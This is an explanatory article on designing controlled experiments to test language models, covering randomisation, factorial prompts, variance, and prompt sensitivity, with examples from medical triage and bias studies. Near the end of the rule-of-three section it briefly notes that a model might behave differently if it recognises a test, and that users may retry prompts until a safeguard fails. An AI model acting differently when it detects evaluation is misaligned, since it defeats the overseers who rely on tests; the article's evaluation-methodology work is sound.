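# Controlled experiments for testing language models for reliability and harm

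## What turns a test of a language model into a controlled experiment?

A large language model is a computer program that engineers fit to an enormous body of writing so that it can generate a likely continuation of whatever text a user supplies. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are products built around such models. Developers, academics and governments all test language models. The EU's AI Act mandates evaluations of the most advanced ones, and laws in New York and California require public reporting of safety evaluations (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026, *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*).

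Most tests give a model a fixed list of questions and count the right answers. A controlled experiment compares two or more conditions that differ in one chosen respect and measures the effect of that difference. The best-known version is medicine's randomised controlled trial (RCT), which randomly assigns people to receive a treatment or go without it.

### Sampled text, and the product around the model

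A model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the text so far it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A setting called temperature controls how far the draw strays from the likeliest token. If z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, then

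P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

Suppose three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at a temperature of T = 1. At T = 0.5, the same scores give probabilities of about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and as T approaches zero, the software picks the most likely token every time. At ordinary settings, two runs of the same prompt can draw different tokens early on. Each later draw depends on the text so far, so the two runs can end in opposite recommendations.

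Setting the temperature to zero does not remove all the variation. Dirnagl (2025), in *AI in Medicine*, lists hardware and software versions, alongside randomness, among the reasons AI results fail to reproduce. His piece is a polemical column and reports no measurements, but ordinary rounding can explain how hardware affects results. Different chips add long lists of numbers in different orders and round them differently, and a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens the model picks.

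A single answer is one sample from the answers a model could give, so a tester who asks a question once learns little about how reliably the model answers it. A model that answers a question correctly with probability 0.8 has only about a one-in-three chance of answering it correctly five times in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

Users usually interact with a product built around a language model. The company has added a system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's words), filters that block some inputs or outputs, and often tools such as web search. Any of these can change while the model stays the same. Published trials are often vague about what they tested. *Reporting Gaps and Challenges in Randomized Trials of Generative AI* (Ko, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 reports of trials in which patients, clinicians or lay people used generative AI for a medical purpose. Only 20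 (27.0%) gave the system prompt, and 17 (23.0%) fully reported the version, a strict standard that also required details such as whether the version changed during the trial. The missing system prompts are harder to excuse, although half the reports concerned off-the-shelf commercial products, whose system prompts the researchers may never have seen.

### Benchmark, red-teaming, experiment

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and it measures how often a system succeeds on those tasks. In red-teaming, experts search for inputs that make a system fail in a given way, and one such input is enough to show that it can. Because the experts choose each attempt based on the last, their tally doesn't measure how often the system fails for ordinary users. Paskov and colleagues add that red-teaming often lacks the controlled structure that reliable causal estimates need. An experiment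 measures how changing one thing affects another.

A test of a language model becomes a controlled experiment when it compares conditions that differ only in the factor being studied, whatever the test material. For example, a benchmark becomes an experiment when a researcher gives a model the same 200 questions with and without a safety instruction in its system prompt and holds everything else fixed. Comparing two rival models on those questions is a less clear case. The comparison is fair for a buyer choosing between them, because the choice of model is the treatment. But a scientist who wants to know why one model does better can learn almost nothing from it, because the two differ in training data, size and much else.

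*How Can the Clinical Aptitude of AI Assistants Be Assayed?*, a viewpoint article on medical chatbots, argues that no benchmark can replace a randomized controlled trial. Even if a model imitated a good clinician perfectly, it argues, patients could be worse off, for instance because the chatbot became another barrier between them and a human clinician. This is right about patients, but not every question about a model needs a trial with people in it. To find out whether an added instruction makes a model refuse more requests, researchers need only examine the model's outputs.

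### The average treatment effect

The *unit* is what a researcher assigns to a condition: a person, a school class, or a prompt. The *treatment* is the condition whose effect the researcher is testing, an *arm* is one of the groups being compared, and the *outcome* is what the researcher measures on each unit. The *estimand* is the exact quantity the study is meant to estimate. The question "Does AI help programmers?" is too vague to be an estimand, but it can be narrowed to something close to one: "the mean change in hours needed to fix a bug, for professional programmers with four weeks' access to a named version of a named assistant, compared with the same work without AI."

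*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) provides a template for reporting results. A finding should name the population and task, the form of AI access, the estimated change with its uncertainty, the human outcome, the comparison condition and the study period. According to the paper, a claim that can't be stated in this form usually goes beyond the evidence.

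Each unit has two *potential outcomes*: Y(1), its outcome under the treatment, and Y(0), its outcome under the comparison condition. The average treatment effect is the mean difference between them,

ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)],

where E stands for the average over all units. The obstacle is that nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person at the same moment. Imagine all the same that somebody could, for six people who sit a test marked out of 100.

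| Person | Without the model, Y(0) | With the model, Y(1) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 82 | +2 |
| B | 75 | 79 | +4 |
| C | 70 | 74 | +4 |
| D | 55 | 61 | +6 |
| E | 50 | 57 | +7 |
| F | 45 | 52 | +7 |
| Mean | 62.5 | 67.5 | +5 |

The true average effect is 5 points. Now let people please themselves. A, B and C are the strongest and also the keenest on new tools, so they use the model and the others do not. Users average 78.3, non-users average 50, and a naive comparison credits the model with 28.3 points. Only 3.3 of those points are what the users gained. The other 25 are a lead they had anyway. With D = 1 for users and D = 0 for non-users, the general rule is

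E[Y | D=1] − E[Y | D=0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D=1] + {E[Y(0) | D=1] − E[Y(0) | D=0]}.

The part in curly brackets is selection bias, which can be positive or negative. If D, E and F turn to the model because they are struggling, users average 56.7 and non-users 75, so a model that helps all six appears to lower scores by 18.3 points. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, selection bias can be expected to usually make the model look better than it is, since early adopters tend to be more skilled or more motivated.

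Choosing the treated group by lot removes this bias. There are 20 ways to pick three people out of six, and each person is in the treated group in ten of them. Across all 20 draws, the difference between the two groups averages exactly 5. Because the draw is unrelated to ability, the treated group's expected score is E[Y(1)], the average over all six people if treated, and the untreated group's is E[Y(0)], the average over all six if untreated, so the bias term is zero. The draw is also unrelated to traits that no researcher thought to measure, which is the method's main advantage.

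Any single draw can still give a result that is far off. Comparing A, D and F with B, C and E gives a difference of zero, and one draw in 20 reproduces the misleading 28.3. Randomisation removes the systematic error but leaves chance error, which shrinks as the sample grows.

### Experiments without people, and trials with them

A *model-only experiment* randomises or systematically varies the inputs to a model and measures its outputs, with no users involved. Unlike in a drug trial, researchers can give the same model the same prompt under both conditions, starting afresh each time, and repeat this hundreds of times. For that prompt, Y(1) and Y(0) are then averages, and researchers can estimate both. They cannot do this with people, because someone who has just solved a case with a chatbot's help has already seen the answer.

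A *human trial* randomly assigns people to use a language model or not, and measures what happens to them or their work. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) describes one with 1,298 participants and ten medical scenarios. The trial randomly assigned participants either to get help from one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to use a source of their own choosing. It measured whether they identified the underlying condition and chose a suitable course of action. In this trial, the person is the unit and access to a model is the treatment.

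Many human trials are called *uplift studies* because they estimate how much access to a model improves people's performance at a task. Paskov and colleagues call the term a misnomer because some of these studies find no improvement. OpenAI has also used "uplift" in a different sense, for the gain from one model version to the next, in comparisons that involve no people.

### One stable treatment, no interference

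Writing Y(1) as a single number per unit assumes that the treatment is the same for every unit that receives it, and that one unit's treatment does not affect other units' outcomes. Statisticians call these two assumptions together the stable unit treatment value assumption.

A chatbot experiment can keep its treatment stable, even though no two participants have the same conversation, by defining the treatment as access to one fixed configuration of the product. What people type and what the chatbot replies are then part of the effect. The stability assumption fails if the provider updates the model partway through the experiment. Early and late participants have then used different products, and the estimate blends two effects and may describe neither. *Intervention fidelity* is how closely the system participants actually used matches the one the study specified.

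Interference can occur in an office when an employee with access to the model writes useful templates and shares them with colleagues in the comparison group. If the templates raise every comparison score in the six-person example by 2 points, the expected difference drops from 5 to 3, even though the model is as useful as before. Interference can also occur in model-only experiments if a researcher asks all the questions in one long conversation, because each answer becomes part of the model's input for the next question. Starting a new conversation for every prompt prevents this, provided that the product keeps no memory between conversations.

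Paskov and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners and conclude that the causes of poor intervention fidelity are specific to language-model systems and have little or no precedent in earlier trials. They rate interference as an old problem for which the standard remedies are no longer enough. These ratings are the researchers' own judgement, and nearly all the interviewees worked at US institutions. Still, the conclusion about fidelity seems plausible, because a language model can change overnight without the investigators knowing, which is hard to imagine happening with a drug in a clinical trial.

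### Four ways to be wrong

A study can satisfy both assumptions and still mislead. Methodologists sort the remaining trouble under four kinds of validity.

A study has *construct validity* if it measures what it claims to measure. *The RepVig framework for designing use-case specific representative vignettes*, a paper on testing symptom checkers, warns that published test cases and their solutions may be part of a language model's training data. A high score on such cases could reflect recall rather than the medical judgement the researcher meant to measure. Even a perfectly randomised study of that score would then give what *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* calls "a credible answer to the wrong question".

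*Internal validity* is whether the treatment caused the difference observed in the study. Randomisation secures it at the start, but later events can undo it. Suppose that the people in the comparison group who find the tasks hardest leave. The group's average then rises, and the model looks less useful than it is. The same guidance contains this example but has the direction wrong, stating that the dropout would inflate the apparent effect.

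*External validity* is whether the effect holds for other people, tasks, settings and versions of the system. A one-hour trial on short, well-defined coding puzzles may show a large gain but poorly predict the effect on a month of work in a shared codebase. RepVig addresses this by first deciding which situation the result should apply to, then sampling the test cases from that situation.

*Statistical conclusion validity* is whether the data support the claim. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. Power is the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size if that effect exists. For two arms of 30 people and a true effect of 0.4 standard deviations, which is moderate by the usual conventions, *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* puts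 the power below 20%. That figure is consistent with the paper's strict threshold for new claims, under which only 1 in 200 studies would give a false alarm when no effect exists. Under the customary threshold of 1 in 20, the power is still only about a third. The median sample in the medical trials that Ko and colleagues reviewed was 100 people, and two arms of 50 have a roughly 50% chance of detecting an effect of that size under the customary threshold.

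### What medicine supplied, and a quarrel over a label

Medicine adopted these safeguards gradually, and some came from other fields. Blinding, which keeps people unaware of who is in which group, goes back at least to 1784, when a French royal commission that included Benjamin Franklin blindfolded people to test mesmerism. The statistician R. A. Fisher argued for randomisation in farm experiments in the 1920s, and the British trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis, published in 1948, became a model for randomised trials in medicine. Drug trial phases, a sequence of progressively larger trials, entered US regulation in the early 1960s after the thalidomide disaster.

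Registration came last, when medical journals began to require it. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) recommends that journals consider a trial only if its investigators entered it in a public registry by the time the first patient consented. One purpose, according to ICMJE's *L. Clinical Trials*, is to prevent selective publication and selective reporting. Under the ICMJE rules of the time, investigators had to register even trials already under way on 1 July 2005 before submitting them to a journal.

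Some medical editors now complain that authors label simulations and analyses of stored data "randomised controlled trials", claiming the prestige of such trials without meeting their requirements. The ICMJE defines a clinical trial as research that prospectively assigns people to an intervention to study its relationship with a health outcome. An experiment that tests only a model assigns no people, so it cannot be a clinical trial, even if it is carefully randomised.

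Studies that randomly assign doctors to diagnose written cases with or without a chatbot are harder to classify. They have people, random assignment and a comparison group, and Ko and colleagues counted them as RCTs. Seventeen of their 74 reports used written cases or standardised scenarios instead of real patient encounters. The label describes the design accurately, and the randomisation supports a causal claim about the doctors' answers, but not about patients, because the studies had none. A reader who sees only the title may well assume that patients took part.

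## How is an experiment run on the model alone?

The main work in a model-only experiment is choosing which cases to send, which details to change and how to count the answers. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, 2026) illustrates most of these choices. It reports a test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health-advice service for consumers, which launched on 7 January 2026. Within four days of the launch, a team at Mount Sinai in New York had sent the service 960 prompts, each asking how soon a patient should see a doctor.

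### Choosing the cases

Ideally, the researcher first defines a population, such as all calls to a medical helpline in one year, and draws cases from it at random. *Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* comes close to this by building written cases from the records of 116117, Germany's medical on-call service. But these cases represent only people who contacted the service and contain only what its system records, often in broad bands such as age ranges.

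For the Mount Sinai study, clinicians wrote 30 scenarios across 21 areas of medicine, ranging from a sore throat to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The coverage is wide, but the share of scenarios that the service gets right is not an estimate of the share of its users who get good advice.

For *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2024) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 500 emergency-department cases to match published US figures on patients' ages and complaints. Two physicians checked 200 of the cases and found that fewer than 5% needed revision. Matching the published figures makes the mix of complaints realistic, but a case written by a model may well be tidier than a real patient's notes.

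### Changing one detail, or four at once

In a *paired counterfactual* design, the researcher copies a case, changes one detail, and sends both versions to the model. If the answers differ consistently across many such pairs, and nothing else changed, the detail caused the difference. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) paired patients' questions with doctors' versions of the same problem, but the wording and at least one clinical detail also changed, so the difference in answers reflects all of these changes together.

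Small choices in the template also affect what a comparison measures. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* mentions race in its prompts only when the patient is Black. Its "race effect" is therefore the effect of mentioning that a patient is Black rather than leaving race out, which may differ from the effect of writing "Black" instead of "White".

A *factorial* design varies several details and tests every combination. The Mount Sinai team varied four details: the patient's race, the patient's gender, an "anchoring" sentence in which family or friends played down the symptoms, and a sentence about an obstacle to getting care. Each detail had two settings, giving 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. The team also wrote each of the 30 scenarios with and without findings such as blood results and vital signs. This produced 60 written cases, or vignettes, and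 60 × 16 = 960 prompts.

Testing every combination takes fewer runs because each answer is used in all four comparisons. For any one vignette, the effect of the anchoring sentence is the average of the eight answers with it minus the average of the eight without it, and the same 16 answers also give the effects of race, gender and obstacles. Changing one detail at a time would take 40 runs for the same precision: eight of the plain version and eight for each of the four changes.

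A factorial design can also reveal an *interaction*, where the effect of one detail depends on another. With two details, and Y₁₀ standing for the average outcome when only the first is present, the interaction is

(Y₁₁ − Y₀₁) − (Y₁₀ − Y₀₀).

With the same number of runs, the standard error of this quantity (the typical size of its chance error) is twice that of a simple effect. Detecting an interaction as large as a simple effect therefore takes four times as many runs, and many studies that could test for interactions have too few runs to detect them.

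The effects of adding blood results and vital signs show why interactions matter. Among patients who could safely stay at home, these findings cut the share whom the service sent to a doctor unnecessarily from 95.3% to 34.4%. Among emergencies, the share whom it wrongly told to wait rose from 46.9% to 56.2%. That rise could easily be due to chance, but if it is real, a single average across both groups would hide the added danger to emergency patients.

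### Order, layout and scoring

When every case goes through every condition, researchers don't need to randomise which case gets which treatment, but the running order still matters. Five team members sent the ChatGPT Health prompts from separate machines over three days. If all the anchored prompts had gone out on the last day, an overnight change to the product would have looked like an effect of anchoring. Shuffling the order spreads such changes evenly over the conditions.

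The order of answer options matters too, because a model may choose an option for its letter or its place in the list. Shuffling the options between runs turns that bias into noise. The triage prompt always listed its four options from A, stay at home, to D, go to the emergency department. A constant bias largely cancels out when researchers compare two versions of a prompt, but it remains in the raw percentages. On cases with a single right answer, the service scored 35.2% where that answer was A, 93.0% for B, 76.9% for C and 48.4% for D. The team suggests that extreme cases may be rare in the training data. A bias towards the middle of the list would produce the same pattern, although it can't have been very strong, since the service chose D in all 128 runs of a later test with textbook emergencies.

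The triage team started a new conversation for every prompt but sent each exact prompt only once, so it could not measure how often repeating a prompt would have produced a different letter. By contrast, *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, a test of Chinese models, varied five patient details in 19 clinical cases, which gave 32 versions of each case, and ran every version 25 times, for 45,600 responses in all. The repeats let the researchers measure the randomness of the answers very well, but 19 cases give only weak support for conclusions about medicine.

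Researchers should fix the scoring rule before they see any answers. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed only the rule for extracting the final answer from a model's worked solutions to school maths problems. The model's measured accuracy rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same outputs.

The triage team avoided this problem by making the service choose one letter. Three doctors had independently set the correct letters from clinical guidelines, and they agreed closely (a kappa of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement). One peer reviewer objected that real users don't ask for a letter, and that the service might hedge more in an open answer. The prompt also told it to choose a letter when it would normally ask for more information. I would still accept that limitation in a first test, since a person or another model has to grade open answers, and both make errors.

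### Why pairing reduces variance

Cases differ a great deal in difficulty. If a researcher adds a sentence to one set of cases and leaves it out of a different set, any difference in difficulty between the sets adds to the error. Using the same cases in both conditions cancels it. Let σ² be the variance of a single score, n the number of cases in each condition, and ρ the correlation between the two scores for the same case. Then

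Var(difference in means) = 2σ²(1 − ρ) / n.

If the two conditions are run on separate sets of cases, the correlation ρ between their results is 0. If pairing raises ρ to 0.8, the variance of the estimated difference falls to a fifth, so a fifth as many cases give the same precision.

When answers are scored right or wrong, only the cases scored differently under the two conditions affect the result. If a share b of cases goes from right to wrong and a share c goes from wrong to right, the effect is c − b and its variance is [b + c − (c − b)²] / n. Singh calculated how much pairing reduces the number of questions needed to compare a model with a compressed copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely. In 1,707 such comparisons, a typical pair disagreed on 12% of questions. To show that two such models differ by less than two points, a tester would need about 1,855 questions with pairing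 and 7,722 without it. Both figures are for an 80% chance of success when there is no true difference.

The average can stay almost the same even when many individual answers change. In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed copies of the same model scored within 0.58 points of each other on 1,000 maths problems, but they disagreed on 17.66% of the problems. Only the first copy was right on 9.12%, and only the second was right on 8.54%. Similarly, changing a patient's race could make a chatbot's advice more urgent in some cases and less urgent in others without changing the average. A study of bias should therefore report b and c as well as the difference between them.

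### Two thousand answers that count as 364

Repeated runs on one scenario are not independent. A model that gets a scenario wrong once will probably get it wrong again, so the tenth run adds less information than the first. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) measures how alike runs on the same scenario are, as the share of the total variance that lies between scenarios. At an ICC of 1, a model always succeeds on some scenarios and always fails on the others, so repeats add no information. At an ICC of 0, it has the same success rate on every scenario, so a repeat adds as much information as a run on a new scenario.

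With m runs per scenario, the variance of the overall average is larger than it would be for independent runs by a factor called the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC.

Suppose a researcher runs 200 scenarios ten times each, the model succeeds half the time, and the ICC is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 2,000 outputs carry as much information as 2,000 / 5.5 ≈ 364 independent ones. The correct standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 364) ≈ 0.026, or 2.6 percentage points. Treating all 2,000 outputs as independent gives a standard error of 1.1 points and a 95% interval less than half as wide as it should be.

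More repeats hardly help, because even with endless runs, these 200 scenarios could never provide more information than 200 / 0.5 = 400 independent outputs. Running 2,000 scenarios once each would provide 2,000 independent outputs. Researchers need repeats to measure how consistent a model is, but those who want an overall success rate should usually spend the money on new scenarios. They can get the standard error right without estimating the ICC by averaging the runs within each scenario and calculating the error from the 200 averages.

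Ignoring the grouping can also produce a spurious finding. ChatGPT Health stated its confidence in each answer, averaging 79.3% when it was right and 76.1% when it was wrong. That gap was highly significant when the answers were treated as independent (p < 0.001), but not when Ramaswamy's team compared answers within the same case (p = 0.468). The service stated somewhat higher confidence on easier cases, but its confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones within a case.

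The same correlation that widens the error on an overall rate narrows the error on a comparison within scenarios, which is why pairing works. But the comparison applies only to those scenarios unless there are enough of them to show how much the effect varies. The triage team learned this when testing for a notice that points users to a crisis line. In one scenario about suicidal thoughts, the notice appeared in all 16 runs without test results and in none of the 16 runs with normal results. The difference was highly significant, and adding test results seemed to suppress the notice. The team then tested more scenarios of this kind, and in one of them the notice appeared in all 16 runs with results and in only seven without them. Across seven scenarios in two forms each, ten of the 14 vignettes never triggered the notice. The original p-value was correct for the first scenario but provided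 almost no evidence about the effect of test results in general.

### What 960 answers can support

The team specified eight hypothesis tests in advance, and only one was significant after correction for multiple testing. It tested the effect of the anchoring sentence in borderline cases, where the doctors accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency. The advice differed from that for the plain version of the case in 8 of 240 answers (3.3%) without the anchoring sentence and in 32 of 240 (13.3%) with it. Since the other three details had little effect, the 3.3% is also a rough estimate of how often the advice changes by chance.

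The team's main figure for this effect is an odds ratio of 11.7, with a 95% interval from 3.7 to 36.6. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and this ratio compares them within the same case. Changes became four times as common, although a reader could easily take the ratio to mean twelve times. A sentence that plays down symptoms should make the advice less urgent, but only 21 of the 40 changes went that way. The experiment shows that the sentence makes borderline advice less stable, but not that it reliably lowers the urgency.

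The result for race does not demonstrate equal treatment, as the team acknowledged to its reviewers. In cases that needed prompt care, the service gave insufficiently urgent advice in 19 of 112 answers that mentioned a Black patient and 16 of 112 that didn't. These answers came from only 14 vignettes. The odds ratio was 1.96, with an interval from 0.51 to 7.53, so the data are consistent with anything from a halving of the odds to a sevenfold increase.

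NDTV (2026) reported that the service under-triaged more than half of the simulated emergencies, meaning it treated them as less urgent than they were. The count is correct, at 33 of 64 answers, but all 64 came from two scenarios.

| Emergency | Runs | Wrongly told to wait |
|---|---|---|
| Severe asthma attack | 32 | 28 (87.5%) |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 32 | 5 (15.6%) |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection (added later) | 128 | 0 (0%) |

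The rate is 51.6%, with a 95% interval from 39% to 64% if the 64 answers are treated as independent. The standard error calculated from the two scenario averages is 36 points, which is too large to give a useful interval. Adding the four textbook emergencies lowers the rate to 17%, and a different choice of scenarios could have produced almost any rate. These cases are not a random sample of emergencies, so neither percentage estimates how often the service fails in an emergency.

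One reviewer similarly complained that the model "isn't truly being stress tested 960 times", because most of the variations hardly affected the output. That criticism is fair for the emergency rate but less so for the anchoring effect, which the 16 versions of each case were meant to measure. The team replied that real users write messier prompts, so its error rates are probably a lower bound. I don't think that follows unless real users' emergencies resemble the two in the study. The study does establish that the service repeatedly told a patient with a dangerous asthma attack to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which is serious even without a percentage.

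### The same patient with 32 backgrounds

The largest study of this type began as the work by Omar and colleagues described above. They first wrote 24 versions of each of 500 cases: an unlabeled control and one version for each of 23 labels covering gender, ethnicity, income, housing and sexual orientation. Nine models answered four questions about each version, on how urgent the case was, what tests to order, where to treat the patient, and whether to assess the patient's mental health. That produced 432,000 responses. The study published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025 used 1,000 cases with 32 backgrounds each and collected more than 1.7 million outputs from nine models, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025).

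The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often when the prompt described the patient as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+. They recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. The effects varied greatly in size. In the first version, Omar and colleagues found that GPT-4o was 73.3% more likely to recommend a mental health assessment for an unhoused patient than for the same patient with no label. Across all nine models, the affected labels raised the urgency score by only 0.015 to 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both results were statistically significant, but almost any difference would be with hundreds of thousands of responses.

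The number of comparisons also creates a risk of false positives. Twenty-three labels, nine models and four questions make 828 possible comparisons. At the customary threshold of 1 in 20, about 41 of them would look significant even if no label had any effect. The first version used that threshold. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports that the patterns in the published version survived a correction for multiple testing. The first version also compared labelled cases with controls as if they were separate samples, which lost the benefit of pairing. That mistake tends to hide real effects, so it can't explain the ones the researchers found.

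Randomisation can't settle whether a difference amounts to bias, which is a medical and moral question. A doctor might reasonably admit an unhoused patient whom she would otherwise have sent home to rest, but income is much harder to defend as a reason to order a scan. The researchers therefore also compared the models' advice with doctors' judgement. UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, a university summary of the work, reports that the differences did not match what doctors would recommend.

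### When nothing goes wrong

The usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, uses a normal approximation, which assumes that estimates from repeated studies would follow a bell-shaped curve. This works well with hundreds of independent cases and rates near 50%, but poorly with small samples or rates near 0 or 100%. In the version of the asthma scenario without test results, ChatGPT Health told the patient to wait in 15 of 16 runs. The usual formula gives an interval from 82% to 106%, and the upper end is impossible. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative that cannot go past 100%, runs from 72% to 99%.

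The failure is worst when a researcher sees no harmful answers at all. The estimated rate is then zero, the estimated standard error is zero, and the formula implies certainty. A better approach is to ask how high the true rate could be without making a clean result surprising. If each run fails with probability p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the upper 95% bound:

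n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. A hundred clean runs show only that the failure rate is probably below 3%. To bound it at 1 in 10,000, a researcher needs about 30,000 clean runs. Even at that rate, a service with a million conversations a day could have 100 failures daily. A single failure among the 30,000 runs raises the bound to about 1 in 6,300.

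Repeated runs of the same scenario also weaken the bound. If the 30,000 runs are 3,000 scenarios with ten runs each and the ICC is 0.5, they are equivalent to roughly 5,500 independent runs, and the bound is only about 1 in 1,800. The tester has to assume a value for the ICC, because runs without a failure provide no information about whether failures cluster.

More importantly, the bound applies only to the population of inputs that the researcher sampled from. ChatGPT Health's 128 clean runs on textbook emergencies would give an upper bound of 2.3% if they were independent, yet the same service failed in 28 of 32 runs on the asthma attack. Suppose that a developer obtains 30,000 clean runs, which gives a bound of about 0.01%, but 1% of real conversations are of a kind missing from the sample, and the model fails in half of those. The real failure rate is at least 0.5%, or 50 times the bound.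 The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as in use, which may not be true if it can recognise the test. The bound also doesn't cover a user who tries one prompt after another until a safeguard fails, because that user isn't drawing prompts at random.

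## How much does the wording of the prompt change the result?

*Prompt sensitivity* is a change in a model's output or score caused by rewording or reformatting a prompt without changing its meaning. The Mount Sinai team used one template for all 960 prompts, so its error rates for ChatGPT Health might have been different with another template. The size of the difference depends on the kind of change. A tester can alter a prompt's layout, rephrase it, or add instructions and solved examples. Real users also write prompts that no tester would think of.

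### Layout and synonyms

Early measurements found large effects. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting of prompts, such as the capitals in a label like "Passage", the separator after it and the spacing between fields. They tried ten random formats on each of 53 tasks. The median gap between the best and worst format was 7.5 points of accuracy, and the largest gap they found, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. Gaps persisted with larger models and with more solved examples in the prompt.

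Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, had a model paraphrase task instructions about 5,000 times, discarded the paraphrases that a human checker judged wrong, and tested 20 models on 39 tasks. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" cut one model's average performance by 28% and raised that of a larger model from the same family by 46%. On one task, a model called T0pp ranked first of 11 under one instruction and ninth under another. The researchers picked that pair of instructions because their rankings agreed least, so it shows an extreme case rather than a typical one.

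### What moves current models

Newer models are less affected than older ones by some changes to the prompt, but not by others. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers. The table shows how many points of accuracy models lost under the most damaging change of each type, averaged over the six benchmarks.

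| Type of change | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos, odd spacing, split or merged words | 6.5 | 9.3 | 9.4 |
| Stray characters before and after the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 | 21.6 |
| Added context, such as a persona | 1.6 | 4.8 | 14.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 | 0.0 |

Typing errors hurt the commercial models about as much as the small open one, but stray characters hardly affected the commercial models. Paraphrasing was nearly harmless except for GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues acknowledge that the language model that wrote the paraphrases may have made the questions easier by tidying them up. They also ran each version of a question only once, so some of the changed answers are normal variation between runs.

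Reasoning models, which reason at length in writing before they answer, seem less affected by changes in wording, at least with code. *TREAT* (2025) tested models on program code with surface changes. Performance fell by 28.3% on average for DeepSeek-V3, but by only 2.8% for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model built on the same base, and not at all for GPT-5. It is unclear whether this holds for ordinary questions, because *Brittlebench* ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. When *Brittlebench* had Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step, the model's average loss from the three most damaging word-level changes fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Among agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that sensitivity to paraphrased instructions still varied substantially between models, with modest improvements in the latest ones.

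Results vary partly because testers write prompts that barely state the task. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared such prompts with prompts that named the task and the permitted answers. With the clearer prompts, the standard deviation across ten prompts fell from 14.4 points to 0.6 for LLaMA-3.1-8B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. On news classification, though, clearer instructions often lowered accuracy and widened the spread. Adding two solved examples per answer category helped more consistently. These examples make a test more stable, but they also change what it measures, because few users include them with their questions.

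Real requests differ from test prompts in style and content. *RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 718 requests that programmers had sent to coding agents with the problem statements in two standard coding benchmarks. Of the real requests, 87% were casual in tone, while 94% of the benchmark problems were formal. When the team rewrote 381 benchmark problems to match the real requests, the success rates of seven models fell by 6.4 points on average. Casual style alone had small effects, and most of the loss seems to come from information that real users leave out.

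*How Important is `Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) added realistic user errors to translation prompts and found that misspellings hurt translation the most, while clumsy or simplified phrasing mattered less and sometimes helped. The choice of the original prompt had a larger effect than most of the errors.

### How much of this is bad scoring?

Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of the reported sensitivity comes from the scoring software rather than the models. Many multiple-choice tests count the listed option to which the model assigns the highest probability as its choice, instead of using the answer it writes. Other tests search the written answer for an exact string, so a correct answer in an unexpected form scores zero, and some prompts lead to unexpected forms more often than others.

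The team tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates. They scored most of the benchmarks twice, once with the usual rules and once with a second language model that judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across templates under the usual rules. Guessing would score about 25% on a test with four options, so the lowest figure suggests that the scoring had broken down. With the judge, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5. The average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the judge. Twelve scores with a standard deviation of 0.5 can't differ by that much, so the figure is probably a slip for 1.7.)

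This is a serious objection to the early work. Sclar and colleagues mainly compared option probabilities, and Mizrahi and colleagues used exact string matching for most of their tasks, so their headline figures don't show how much of the spread came from wrong answers. Later evidence also supports the objection. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), which tested small open models, attributed a format effect on ARC-Challenge to the scoring pipeline and left it out of its measure of spread.

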